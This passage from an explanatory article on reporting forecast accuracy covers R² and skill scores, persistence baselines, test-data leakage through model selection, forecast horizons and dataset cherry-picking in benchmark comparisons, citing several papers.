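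A skill score keeps most of what Chicco and colleagues like about R², but uses a forecast suited to the series as its baseline instead of the mean. It also shares a weakness they acknowledge in R², that negative scores have no lower limit and are hard to interpret on their own.

### What a report should state

A reader needs six pieces of information to judge a forecast. The table gives them for the 24-month example, assuming every forecast was too low.

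| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of R² | One minus SSE over SST, using the mean of the test months |
| Data split | First 10 months for fitting, next 24 for testing, no settings chosen on the test months |
| Horizon | One month ahead |
| Baseline | Persistence; last value plus last change |
| Error in units | RMSE of 15 units, mean error of −15 |
| Relative error | RMSE 1.5 times that of persistence; the other baseline makes no errors |

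Many papers give only some of this information. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, for example, describes MAE, RMSE and R² as complementary. MAE and RMSE measure the size of the errors well, but the only baseline is the mean, which R² uses for comparison.

The description of the data split should include how the researchers chose the model. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for forecasts aimed at small farmers, recommends that developers state precisely how they separated training from test data and what selection or fine-tuning they did on the test data. In its example, a group trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025, which the group calls held-out data. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, and they turn out much worse in use. This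 would happen if the group had chosen among many models by their scores on 2021 to 2025.

The horizon should reflect when the inputs become available. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they see it the next morning, when it is in practice a same-day forecast.

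*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* asks for a baseline that includes climatology or persistence, plus the leading open-source models. A new forecast can beat the long-run average by 30% and still be worse than an open-source model's forecast.

Researchers who compare methods across several datasets should also explain how they chose the datasets. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 common benchmark datasets and on smaller selections of them. With a suitable choice of four datasets, a typical number in published work, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.
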